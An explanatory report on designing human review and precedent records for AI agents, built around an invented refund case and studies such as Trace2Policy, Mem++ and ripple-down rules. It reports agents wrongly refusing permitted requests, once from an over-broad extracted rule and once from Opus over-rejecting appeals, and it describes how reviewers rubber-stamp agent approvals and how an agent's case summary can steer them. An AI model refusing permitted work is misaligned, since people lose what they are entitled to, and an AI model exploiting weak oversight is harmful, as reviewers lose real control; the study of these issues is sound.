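Some reviewers do not consider the answer at all. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are safe.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But a rate that low is hard to explain by indifference alone.

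A reviewer like this makes an approval nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the invented agent is wrong in 6% of cases, and that the manager approves every correct decision and catches 13.6% of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved decision is wrong is then

(0.06 × 0.864) / (0.06 × 0.864 + 0.94) ≈ 5.2%

so her approval has reduced the chance of error by less than one percentage point. If she caught 95% of wrong decisions, it would fall to about 0.3%. The retailer can estimate her catch rate as Anthropic did, by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to her queue and stopping them before they reach a customer.

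People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A retailer might therefore learn more by asking a manager to review one proposed rule about promises made by staff than by asking her to review fifty individual refunds.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

In blind review, a person decides a case before seeing the system's answer. In the invented example, the manager would read the customer's messages, the purchase record and the policy, then record a decision and a reason. The software would then show her the agent's recommendation, and she could change her mind.

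The retailer should keep both of the manager's answers, because they have different uses. The first is independent evidence of what she thinks. The second is usually better for the customer, since the agent may have found a promise that she overlooked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy, while wrong advice reduced it to below the unaided level. Permanently hiding the agent's answer from the manager would lose the benefit of correct advice.

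Blind review also prevents a manager from approving a decision without reading the case, although a manager in a hurry can still guess. The agent can still influence her if it writes the case summary, because it selects the facts she sees. She therefore needs the original messages as well.

How much time deciding blind adds depends on how much work the system would otherwise save. Schroeder and colleagues found that workers took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Deciding blind was at least no slower in that study, but at TikTok Pay an expert needs about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch, and He and colleagues report that answering one of ARIA's questions is much faster. At 12 minutes each, answering all 3,121 questions blind would have taken about 620 hours, compared with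 nearly 2,400 hours to review all 11,846 cases.

An organisation can limit the cost of blind review by reserving it for decisions it will use to teach or test the system, such as proposed exceptions, held-out cases and the random audit. Managers can see the agent's answer when they decide other refunds, provided that nobody later treats those approvals as independent evidence.

### How far colleagues differ

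Even careful, independent reviewers may disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy specialist Olivier Sibony call unwanted variation in professional judgement "noise". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, they describe measuring it with a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its people and compares their answers.

The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* dates it to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same policy. The median difference was 55%, and claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For example, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55% of their average. At an investment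 firm, analysts who valued the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average.

These figures come from the consultants' own accounts of their work and concern amounts of money. Managers who only have to approve or refuse a routine refund will probably agree much more often. Still, *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) includes the example of a customer complaint whose outcome depends on who handles it, which is close to the refund case. According to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, most noise comes from differences in how people treat particular cases, and less from some people being stricter overall. If that holds for the retailer, adjusting for each manager's general strictness cannot fix the problem.

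A small audit in which six managers each review ten altered requests would cost only $300 at $5 per review. The managers should answer separately, before any meeting. Sibony points out that if the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else moves towards it. Kahneman adds that in most case conferences one person prepares the material, which gives the others something to agree on and hides disagreement the meeting could have revealed.

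### Vote, owner or appeal

When the managers disagree, the retailer needs a way to choose which answer the agent learns. Voting works well against accidental mistakes. If each manager is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The retailer can save money by asking the third manager only when the first two disagree, which happens in 9.5% of cases. If a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $200, the average cost is about $12 per case, compared with $15 for a single manager. If all three managers see the agent's answer first, their mistakes are no longer independent and much of this benefit disappears.

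Voting works less well when the managers want different things. Suppose one refunds any late customer who has a promise, another refunds anyone who was on a trip, and a third refunds anyone less than a week late.

| Late customer | Promise manager | Trip manager | Delay manager | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has only a promise | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Has a promise and was on a trip | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
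| Has none of the three features | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The majority of managers approves whenever a customer has at least two of the three features. No manager holds this rule or could explain it to a customer. An agent trained on their pooled decisions, with no record of who made each one, could easily learn it.

Voting on the features is no better. For each of the three features (a promise, a trip and a short delay), two of the three managers would say it is not required. An agent that followed these votes would require none of them, so it would refund every late customer, including those whom all three managers would refuse. Philosophers call this conflict between votes on reasons and votes on outcomes the discursive dilemma.

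Averages have a similar weakness. Kahneman and Sibony recommend averaging independent judgements, which makes sense when people are estimating something with a true value, such as the resale price of a returned coat. But if one manager thinks a staff promise adds nothing to the deadline and another thinks it adds 60 days, the average is 30 days, which the first would consider too generous and the second would consider a broken promise.

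A designated owner avoids these mixtures, because one person decides what the retailer does about staff promises and can explain why. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that organisations should name a person who is responsible for such decisions and can object without penalty. The disadvantage is that the owner's quirks and inconsistencies become company policy.

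If the rule has an owner, any manager at the retailer could still override the agent for the customer in front of her, but only the owner's decision would change how the agent treats later customers. ARIA ranks its stored guidance by multiplying scores for validity, recency and relevance, so newer advice has an advantage regardless of the expert's authority. That is reasonable when the regulations have changed, but not when two experts simply disagree. ARIA can ask for clarification if it detects a contradiction, but someone still needs the authority to settle it.

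In an appeal system, managers decide cases as they arise and a senior person settles the ones they disagree about. This takes little of her time, but some customers wait longer for an answer. She should ask the managers for their reasons, since they may only have read the policy's wording differently.

Appeals that depend on complaints give her a lopsided view, because customers contest refusals but never refunds. She could spend years correcting managers who are too strict without hearing about one who is too generous. To prevent this, the retailer could also send her every case on which two managers disagreed, whether or not the customer complained.

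## Keeping a record of past decisions

An owner's ruling on staff promises is little use if the next manager cannot find it, or finds only the word "approved". The retailer needs a record that lets a person or an agent compare a new case with the old one and work out whether the old decision settles it.

### What to write down

For the invented refund, the record might look like this. The policy version, the dates and the condition of the item are new details.

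| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts known at the time | The customer asked for a refund on day 34, four days late. A staff member had told her that she could return the item after a trip, and she has been on the trip. She is returning one item, unused. |
| Policy version | Returns policy 7: refunds within 30 days, nothing on staff promises |
| Decision | Refund approved |
| Reason | A staff member promised her a return, which outweighs a delay of four days |
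| Decided by | The branch manager; the owner of the returns policy agreed that the decision should guide later cases |
| Reach | All branches, where a message or note confirms the promise |
| Lapses | On 30 June next year, or when the returns policy changes, if that is sooner |

The record should contain the facts the manager had when she decided, even if some later turn out to be false. It should note that the item was unused, because otherwise a later reader could not tell whether she had been willing to refund a used one. It should also include the policy version, which determines how large the exception was. If the retailer later cuts its deadline to 14 days, a customer on day 34 is 20 days late, and the manager never agreed to an exception that large.

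*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes a similar format for rules taken from company documents. Each entry holds one rule and gives its name, source and purpose, the situations it applies to and the action it requires. A single decision needs an expiry date more than a company-wide rule does, but the core format doesn't include one. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, recommends storing evidence with its origin, the situations it applies to and its expiry.

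The agent can fill in the facts, the policy version and the decision, but the manager has to explain the reason for the decision and how widely it should apply. She should also check the facts, because models often leave some out when they write up what they have learned.

### What a precedent commits later deciders to

Common-law courts must decide cases consistently with earlier decisions, and legal philosophers have long argued over what that requires. The philosopher John Horty offers a precise answer, the reason model (Horty, 2025). In this model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it gives above the reasons on the other side. Later courts may decide as they like, provided they do not contradict an earlier ranking.

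Applied to the invented refund, the model works as follows:

1. List the facts that favour a refund (the promise and the trip) and the facts against it (a delay of less than a week).
2. Take the reason that the manager gave, which was the promise alone.
3. Conclude that the promise outweighs everything that counted against the refund in this case. Here that was only the short delay.
4. For a later case, check whether a refund or a refusal would reverse this ranking. If only one of them is possible without reversing it, the precedent settles the case.

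Let U be the set of facts that the manager gave as her reason, and let Y be the set of all facts against her decision. The precedent ranks W below Z, written W < Z, whenever W is a set of facts from Y and Z is a set of facts on the winning side that contains U. A collection of precedents is consistent if no two sets W and Z have both W < Z and Z < W. A new decision must keep the collection consistent. In the refund case, U is {promise} and Y is {short delay}, so the precedent gives {short delay} < {promise}.

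| Later case | Does the precedent settle it? |
|---|---|
| Promise, four days late, no trip | Yes, refund. The only opposing fact is one that the promise outweighs. |
| Promise, trip, four days late, used item | No. The manager has never weighed a promise against use. |
| Promise, trip, two months late | No. A long delay is a different and weightier opposing fact. |
| Trip, four days late, no promise | No. The manager did not rank the trip by itself above a delay. |

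The manager can still decide the case of the used item either way. If she refuses because the item was used, she adds the ranking {promise, trip} < {used item}. This is compatible with the first decision, and it means that a promise will not be enough for the next customer with a used item. If she approves because of the promise, the promise will outweigh both use and a short delay in later cases. But she cannot refuse just because the customer is four days late, since that would rank a short delay above a promise, the reverse of the retailer's first decision.

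Horty shows that this model is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which courts treat precedents as rules that they may narrow but not otherwise change. The narrowed rule must still give the original result in the original case. Suppose the manager had stated her decision as "refund late customers who have a promise". She could later add "unless the item is used". She could not switch to "refund late customers who have been on a trip", because that would cover people without a promise. She also could not add "if they return at least two items", because the original customer returned only one.

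In this model, recording the reason for a decision also lets the retailer apply that decision to more cases. Without a reason, the retailer can compare only the facts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes that version, in which a precedent forces the same outcome only if the new case has all the facts that supported the outcome and no additional facts against it. The precedent would then not cover a customer who has a promise but took no trip, because the trip may have been what persuaded the manager. It would cover her if the manager had recorded the promise as the reason.

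At the other extreme, the paper describes a strict version, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. An agent that reads "a staff member promised her a return" this way will refund used items and items returned two months late. A language model with the record in its prompt could easily make this mistake, so the retailer should instruct it to check for new facts that weigh against a refund before it follows a precedent, and to escalate if it finds any.

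Horty's model is a theory about courts, and whoever applies it must still do the hardest part, which is deciding which facts count and which side each one favours. An agent that misses the fact that the item is used will wrongly conclude that the precedent settles the case.

### Finding the right precedent

Models usually get access to stored documents through retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into passages and gives the model the ones closest in meaning to the request. It measures closeness with the same lists of numbers that can show how unusual a request is.

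Searching the record for the passages most similar to a request works well when the request and the relevant passage are about the same thing. Suppose a customer writes after the return deadline that her headphones pinch, and adds that someone in the shop said she could bring them back after her holiday. The closest passages will probably be about uncomfortable headphones. A precedent about a promise made by staff may rank much lower if it concerned a coat, and a general rule that every refund needs proof of purchase may rank lower still, because it mentions neither headphones nor holidays.

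*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* reports a test in which this happened. The SAP researchers built an agent that handles employees' purchase requests. The agent had to create a valid request with the right item, quantity and supplier, or refuse one that broke the rules. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. Five contained 11 purchasing rules, and the other four were irrelevant. The agent attempted ten requests four times each, with three levels of access to the rules.

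| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the rules | 30% | 30% |
| Retrieval of the five closest passages | 70% | 80% |
| Shared memory of single rules | 88% | 95% |

The figures measure how often the agent complied with policy. In one scenario, an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre (the department that would pay). A finance document required a cost centre for every purchase, but retrieval missed the document because its wording was unrelated to notebooks, so the agent created the request.

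The shared memory avoids this by tagging each rule with details such as the kind of document or the department it concerns. It is designed to filter rules by tag before comparing their wording, so a rule tagged for all purchase requests can come up whatever the employee wants to buy. Tags also separate rules that read almost identically but belong to different subsidiaries. The retailer could tag its precedent "late return" and "staff promise", and have the agent search by the features of the case as well as by the customer's words.

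The results are encouraging, but the advantage over plain retrieval was seven attempts out of 40 with GPT-4.1 and six with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. Retrieving more than five passages might have closed some of the gap. The researchers chose not to test an agent that reads every document, because large companies have too many, but the comparison would have been easy with only nine documents.

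With the shared memory, most of the remaining errors were refusals of requests that the rules allowed. The researchers traced them to a rule that the software had extracted from a document and saved with too broad a scope. In the proposed design, a program checks each new entry for duplicates and conflicts, and a human expert then accepts, edits or rejects it. This check matters more for a shared memory than for one agent's instructions, because every agent that consults the memory will repeat any mistake in it. The reach is therefore the field to check most carefully in the refund record.

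### Records that contradict one another

Horty's earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes courts as jointly building up a ranking of reasons, each adding to it as cases arise. Several managers could build a store of precedents in the same way, but they may contradict one another. For example, one manager might refund a customer who is four days late and has a promise. Another might refuse a customer who is just as late and has both a promise and a trip, citing the delay. If a third customer then arrives with the same facts as the second, the first decision requires a refund and the second requires a refusal.

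Software can detect a conflict like this when a manager saves the second decision, if both records list their facts and reasons in the same terms. The owner can then settle the conflict before the third customer arrives. But in most organisations, past decisions are scattered across emails, tickets and meeting notes, and nobody has put them into a common form.

*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an organisation changes a decision, somebody usually writes a new document and leaves the old one in place. If a company sets a policy in spring, amends it in summer and drops it in autumn, its files will hold three separate documents about that policy. Many memory systems for AI agents extract facts from each document as it arrives, and some overwrite an older fact when a newer one conflicts with it. If the newer document was only a proposal, such a system loses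 the decision that is still in force.

Mem++ keeps every document whole, with its date and its author if known. When someone asks about a particular date, the system excludes later documents, searches the rest by wording and by meaning, and reserves three of its 50 results for the most recent matches. A language model then uses the results to determine which version applies.

The researchers tested Mem++ on OrgMemBench, a set of 73 questions about 443 documents from one fictional organisation over 18 months. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions, and the table compares scores out of 100 for Mem++ and plain retrieval.

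| Kind of question | Mem++ | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Supersession (a later decision replaces an earlier one) | 67.7 | 66.1 |
| Audit replay | 83.0 | 40.9 |
| Contradiction | 47.2 | 75.4 |
| Justification chain (the reasons behind a decision) | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| All questions, including two other kinds | 57.6 | 55.0 |

Mem++ clearly beat the systems that extract facts, the best of which scored 44.5 overall. Its small lead over plain retrieval comes from audit replay, and it did much worse than plain retrieval on contradictions. That gap was almost as wide with GPT-4o mini, an older model.

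The test could not show whether knowing the author helps to resolve a contradiction, because the benchmark supplied no author field and every document carried the same placeholder, although some names appeared in the text. For the retailer, resolving a contradiction often depends on who wrote each statement. If in June the owner of the returns policy limits promises to two weeks, and in July a shop assistant tells a colleague that they last a month, the June ruling still stands. A model that can compare only the dates may well choose the shop assistant's statement because it is more recent.

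No method scored above 23 on justification chains, which is a worse sign for anyone hoping to recover precedents from old documents. A better model may not be enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much more capable than GPT-4.1 mini, scored only 57.0 overall with Mem++. However, it read only the first 40,000 characters of the material, which may have held it back. If the reason for a decision is this hard to piece together afterwards, the retailer should ask the manager for it at the time.

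### Context graphs and stale records

Investors have also taken an interest in recording the reasons for decisions. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital published *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, an essay by Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg. It proposes "context graphs", which link an organisation's past decisions, and the reasons for them, to the customers, contracts and systems involved. The research firm Forrester summarises the thesis as a prediction that the next trillion-dollar software platforms will be systems of record for decisions. AI agents would fill these systems as a by-product of their work, because the agents are present when people make the decisions.

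The essay is an investor's thesis about where money will be made, and Foundation Capital has also invested in Maximor, a finance software company that the essay presents as an example. The underlying idea is still reasonable, because an agent that escalates a late return can save the facts, the manager's answer and her reason with almost no extra work.

Forrester replies that storing reasons is easier than keeping them up to date. Companies have kept maps of their software and equipment for decades, and those maps are always out of date because they need constant correction. Adding reasons makes the problem worse, since a reason can become outdated even when the facts around it are still right. Unless someone keeps track of who made each decision, with what authority and whether it still holds, agents will learn from outdated precedents. The history it describes is hard to dismiss, even though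 Forrester also has a professional interest here. Its article tells enterprise architects, who maintain such maps, that companies will need more of their work.

Forrester also doubts that agents will be present for the decisions that matter most. People often agree on pricing exceptions and credit overrides by phone or in a corridor, where no software records the reason. The same is true of a shop assistant's promise at the counter.

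In a simulation by Wang, an organisation repeatedly chose between workflows and learned from the results. While conditions stayed the same, keeping all the evidence instead of starting afresh raised the average value of a task from 0.452 to 0.480 under one decision rule. When the ranking of the workflows reversed, the old evidence delayed the switch to the better one. The simulation didn't cover precedents, but an agent with fifty old refunds and two recent refusals on file could be slow to change for the same reason.

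An expiry date limits the damage and forces somebody to review each precedent, which a busy retailer would otherwise put off. The policy may change as soon as the week after the manager decides, so the record in this invented example lapses on its expiry date or when the policy changes, whichever comes first. The agent should then stop relying on the record, but the retailer should keep it, because a customer may dispute a refusal months later and the retailer will need to know which precedents applied on the day of the refusal.

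### Favours and mistakes

Some exceptions should never guide another case. Suppose the manager refunds a late customer because the tills broke down and he had to queue for an hour. If she records the reason as "goodwill", goodwill will rank above a short delay in the record, and almost any late customer could ask for it. A more exact reason would help, but if she means the refund as a one-off, she should enter "this customer only" in the reach field.

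Labelling a favour as a one-off may not be enough, since a model that finds a similar case that ended well may follow it anyway. Leaving one-off favours out of the search that the agent uses for guidance is safer, as long as they stay in the accounts and the audit. Managers may then mark every exception as a one-off, because this doesn't commit them to anything, so the retailer should count these favours by reason. By the fourth refund for a long queue, such refunds have become a practice, even if nobody intended it, and the owner should either make it a rule or stop it.

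Mistakes are harder to deal with, because nobody labels them. In law, a precedent binds even if the court got it wrong. Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that later courts have to treat the earlier decision as correct. They can distinguish a new case by pointing to a relevant difference, but only certain courts can overrule the earlier decision. This gives people some certainty about how the law applies to them. A retailer also has reason to treat similar customers alike, but it can correct its mistakes much more readily than a court can.

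By repeating a mistake, an AI agent can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose the agent follows one bad precedent in five later cases, and the software stores each decision as a new precedent. A search for the five closest records may then return five matching decisions that all repeat the same error. The store should contain only decisions by people with the authority to set precedents. The agent's decisions should go in a separate log that records which precedent it followed in each case.

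A second opinion costs little compared with a wrong precedent that is applied to later cases. If the retailer has 200 precedents and managers are wrong 5% of the time, about ten of the precedents are wrong. If each precedent settles four later cases and a wrong decision costs $200, each wrong precedent costs $800 in later cases. Having another manager review all 200 at $5 each would cost $1,000, so the review would pay for itself if she caught two of the ten. She should decide each case before seeing her colleague's answer.

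When the owner overrules a precedent, she should mark it as overruled and record why, instead of deleting it. The retailer can then use the log to find the customers whose cases the agent decided under that precedent, and refund any who were wrongly refused.

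## Writing rules from decided cases

An agent that relies on stored precedents has to work out each time whether an old decision settles the new case. Writing a rule settles this in advance, but a badly written rule repeats the same mistake on every case it covers. Thousands of possible rules fit the refund on day 34, so somebody has to choose one. Builders of expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists) faced this problem in the 1980s, and one of their solutions suits an organisation that learns from one case at a time.

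### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and R. Jansen proposed ripple-down rules in 1988, drawing on experience of maintaining an Australian expert system for thyroid tests. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales course page, they argued in a 1990 paper that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts instead justify the conclusion, and they fit the justification to the case in front of them. An expert's general rule will therefore tend to fail on some later case. Compton and Jansen's method has the expert compare two cases instead of stating a general rule.

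Suppose the retailer starts with one rule, to refuse refund requests made after day 30, and refunds everyone else. The software stores the rule with the case of a customer who asked on day 45 and gave no reason, and then receives the day-34 request.

1. The software applies the rule and refuses.
2. The manager overrides it and approves the refund.
3. The software shows her the new case beside the stored one and lists the differences. The new customer is four days late instead of 15, and she has a promise and a trip.
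4. The manager picks the difference that matters to her, which is the promise.
5. The software checks that this condition is true of the new case and false of the stored one. It then attaches an exception to the rule and stores the day-34 case with it.

Byeong Ho Kang, who later extended the method with Compton, describes this to the University of Tasmania as an interview. The software learned one answer from an earlier case, the expert has now given a different one for a new case, and she has to say how the two cases differ.

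Months later, a customer with a promise asks for a refund on day 90. The exception covers her, so the software proposes one, but the manager refuses. This time the software compares her with the day-34 customer, and the manager replies that she is more than two weeks late.

| Rule | When the software checks it | Condition | Decision | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | The request comes after day 30 | Refuse | Day 45, no promise |
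| 2 | When rule 1 applies | A staff member promised a return | Refund | Day 34, promise and trip |
| 3 | When rule 2 applies | The customer is more than two weeks late | Refuse | Day 90, promise |

The last rule that applies gives the decision. The day-34 customer still gets her refund after the manager adds rule 3, because she is only four days late and the software would have rejected any condition for rule 3 that she met. Rule 3 cannot affect the day-45 customer either, because she has no promise and her case ends at rule 1. A new exception can change only cases that would otherwise have ended at the rule above it.

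This protection covers only cases the software has stored. If a manager had approved a refund for a customer with a promise on day 50 and nobody had kept the case, rule 3 would reverse that decision without warning. The records described in the previous section are therefore useful even to a retailer that prefers rules to precedents.

### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

Pathologists have used the method for decades. An early system called PEIRS, which wrote interpretations of laboratory results, acquired more than 950 rules in nine months of operation. A staff pathologist maintained it as part of his routine duties and did not need to know how to program.

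Beamtree (2023), which sells a version of the software called RippleDown, describes 7.5 million reports that 12 laboratories processed between April and September 2011. The laboratories used 185 separate sets of rules and sent out 85.4% of the reports without a manual check. This figure comes from the vendor and measures how much work the rules saved, not how often they were right.

The method suited these laboratories partly because they had so many reports. Each set of rules handled about 40,000 reports in six months on average, so a mistake affecting one report in a thousand would have turned up about 40 times. The retailer, by contrast, may see a late return after a promise once a year.

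RippleDown also holds back some reports for a person to check, including those with a pattern of results that the system does not recognise and those that the pathologist who wrote the rule wants reviewed. A rule can therefore refer a case to a person instead of giving an answer, which is useful when the expert knows that a case is unusual but has not decided how to handle the next one.

The method has also helped pharmacists look for problems with patients' medicines. In two trials between 2006 and 2012, they missed 36% and 43% of potential problems without the software, and 8% and 4% with it. These figures are weak evidence about the size of the benefit, because they come from a University of Tasmania article that promotes the university's own research and doesn't explain how the trials worked.

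### Weaknesses of adding exceptions

Experts tend to state rules too generally at first and narrow them later with exceptions. In the invented example, any late customer with a promise would get a refund under rule 2, however late, until a manager noticed a case she would refuse. If the agent acts on the rule without review, she may never notice such a case.

The same exception also gets repeated under different rules. Suppose the retailer has another rule that refuses returns without a receipt. A customer who has a promise but no receipt will be refused, and the manager will have to add the same exception under that rule. If the owner of the returns policy later decides that only branch managers can make promises, someone has to find and change every copy. Repetition may be a smaller problem than it appears, because researchers who tried to compress a pathology rule base by removing repetition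 found little to remove.

The order of the cases also matters. If the day-90 customer had come first, rule 1 would have correctly refused her. If the software had then stored her case, the manager could not later have given the promise as the only reason for the day-34 refund, because the day-90 customer had a promise too. The manager would have had to add the short delay as a reason, and the retailer would never have refunded anyone who was months late.

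In simulations, rules built by correcting errors in random order were at least as compact and accurate as rules that a program derived from many cases at once. This is reassuring for a laboratory with hundreds of corrections, but a retailer with three corrections about promises would still get different decisions if the corrections came in a different order.

The software also has to identify which features a case has. Laboratory results mostly arrive as numbers, but a promise appears somewhere in a customer's message, in unpredictable wording. Before language models, a person would have had to read the message and tick a box.

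### Rules from auditors' work at SF Express

Ripple-down rules need an expert on hand for every error. A company with years of decided cases could instead try to extract the rules from its experts' past decisions. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company. Auditors there approve or reject appeals about liability for damaged parcels and assign each appeal to a category.

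1. Software recorded two expert auditors at work, including their clicks, their typing and the pages they visited. This produced 555 recordings.
2. A model that can read screenshots turned 476 of them into structured records. Each lists the systems the auditor consulted, what she looked at, her decision and her reasoning, as far as the model could reconstruct it.
3. A language model used these records to write a first set of rules. They cover which systems to consult, how to decide and how to interpret each system's codes.
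4. The researchers ran the rules on cases with known decisions and sorted the errors into three types. An error is "missing" if no rule covers the case, "wrong" if a rule covers it but gives the wrong action, and "conflict" if several rules apply and disagree.
5. They grouped the errors by cause, wrote one patch for each cause and checked that the patch did not break cases the rules had previously got right.

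People repeated the last two steps for eight rounds, which took about 70 hours of expert time and ended with 62 rules. An automatic version, in which models did the diagnosis and rewriting, took two to three hours and cost $5–$10 per run.

The three types of error need different repairs. For the invented retailer, the day-34 refusal is a "wrong" error, so the 30-day rule needs an exception. A gift with no purchase date might be a "missing" error and need a new rule. If the Christmas returns policy and the ordinary one both apply to an item, someone has to decide which takes priority.

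Grouping the errors by cause means writing fewer patches, which saves work and gives the researchers fewer chances to break something else. In one round, six errors had only two causes, and two patches fixed four of the six.

### Three conventions that nobody had written down

Zha and colleagues found from the errors that the auditors followed three conventions that no document described.

One of them concerned a code for liability. The auditing system displays the current code, which a reviewer may have changed minutes earlier during the same review. In the third round, the researchers added a rule to reject an appeal whenever the code showed shared liability. The rule fitted the error that prompted it, but two rounds later accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. They replaced the rule with an instruction to go by the words describing the reviewer's action and ignore the current code, and accuracy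 returned to 90%. Each round used only 10 to 20 cases, so a drop of 20 points is two to four errors.

Another convention was the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment. It means that the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal.

The last convention was about what counts as agreement. Headquarters sometimes responds to an appeal by doing something other than what the person asked for. An auditor knows that this is not agreement, but the early rules treated any action as agreement.

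An interviewer could easily have missed all three, because experienced auditors no longer notice them. Each one helps a reader work out what somebody at the company has already done with a case, which is easier to recover from records than what the company would want in a case nobody has handled. The errors that remained after eight rounds are consistent with this. The researchers attribute about 40% of them to cases where the right answer was itself ambiguous, 35% to rare combinations of circumstances and 25% to evidence in photographs.

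### Whether the refined rules helped

On the 111 cases used to refine the rules, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 70.3% without rules, 69.2% with the first set and 78.9% with the refined set. The researchers had adjusted the rules to fit these cases, so a fair test needs different cases.

The order reversed on 139 held-out cases. The table shows how often two Anthropic models, since overtaken by stronger ones, correctly decided whether to approve or reject.

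| | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| First rules | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Rules refined by people | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Rules refined automatically (average of three runs) | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Approving every appeal would have scored 77.0%. The rules produced by 70 hours of expert work scored barely higher, and the models scored highest with no rules.

Zha and colleagues call the harm from the first rules "authority displacement". They think a strong model follows an explicit rule even when its own reasoning would have been better. A weaker model loses less by doing this, and Kimi K2.5 improved from 50.4% to 73.2% with the same rules. GLM-5 does not fit the pattern well, because it was nearly as good as Opus without rules and still gained 3.8 points. Even so, the results suggest that an organisation's written rules can make a strong model's decisions worse.

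The refined rules also changed the balance between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, which accuracy doesn't show. About 32 of the 139 appeals deserved rejection. The published rates imply that Opus rejected about 28 appeals without rules, about 18 of them correctly, and about 57 with the refined rules, about 29 of them correctly. The refined rules therefore led to 11 more correct rejections and 18 more wrong ones. They were the better choice if wrongly approving an appeal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

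A comment in the company's program suggests that a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, because staff can reconsider a rejection but cannot reverse an approval. The refined rules also helped Opus assign the category, raising its score from 36.7% to 48.0%. The rules therefore captured some of the company's own standards, which the headline accuracy measures poorly. The experiment still does not support the idea that refined rules generally beat a capable model.

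The baseline score also varied widely. Opus without rules scored 73.3% on the cases used for refinement, 82.7% on the held-out cases and 43.8% on a larger production set, where it had only a minimal prompt. The choice of cases and prompt may therefore affect the score as much as the rules do.

### Rules as code or as a prompt

SF Express tried the refined rules both in a model's prompt and as program code. The program grew to 1,193 lines over 22 days of daily corrections. It was right in 79.6% of 993 production cases, compared with 69.8% for Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt.

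That 9.8-point gap does not isolate the advantage of code because, as Zha and colleagues acknowledge, the program contains additions from those 22 days that the prompt lacks. The program also scored lower than the prompt on the 139 held-out cases, at 74.1%. It missed 23 appeals that deserved rejection, and other versions of the rules caught 22 of these.

The usual reason was that nobody had written code for a rule that required the auditor to reject an appeal that disputes an earlier finding without offering new evidence. Adding the rule would have improved accuracy by less than two points on the production cases, below the team's threshold for a change, but by about six points on the held-out cases. A threshold like this excludes rules for uncommon cases as well as trivial rules.

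The program approved an appeal when none of its rules settled the case. Many designers would instead pass these appeals to a language model, expecting it to do better on unusual cases. The researchers tried this with Opus 4.6, which handled 13% to 20% of cases.

| Cases | Approve every appeal | Program | Program with Opus 4.6 for unsettled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
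| 1,462 held out | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

Adding the model made every result worse, and on two of the three sets the combination did worse than approving every appeal. The researchers blame wrong rejections, because Opus tended to reject appeals even though about three quarters deserve approval. This may not fully explain the decline, since in the recent week the number of correct decisions fell by about 38 while reported wrong rejections rose by only 10.

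The result does not show that approving unsettled cases is good judgement. The program beat blanket approval by only 0.7 points on the held-out production cases, and a default answer that is right three times out of four is hard to improve on. That default may still be wrong on the edge cases the company cares about. The comparison also left out a third option, passing those cases to a person.

All the production figures may also overstate the system's accuracy, because the auditors saw its recommendation before they decided and may have anchored on it. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat for future deployments of this kind.

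*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system built at Fujitsu that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's preferred terms. A model first turns each guideline into a logical formula made of simple facts. For each new agreement, a model answers a yes/no question about each fact and quotes the evidence, and a program then applies the formula.

For the invented retailer, the model would determine whether a staff member promised a return and whether the item is unused. Code would count the days and combine the answers. The model can find the promise in a customer's message, which ripple-down rules could not do. If a decision is wrong, the retailer can also see whether the model misread the message or the rule was wrong.

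Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. Running on GPT-4.1, which has since been superseded, it got 93.4% of them right. The same model with the policy and the rewritten rule in its prompt scored 84.4%, and treating every clause as acceptable would have scored 86.5%. Over ten runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions stayed the same.

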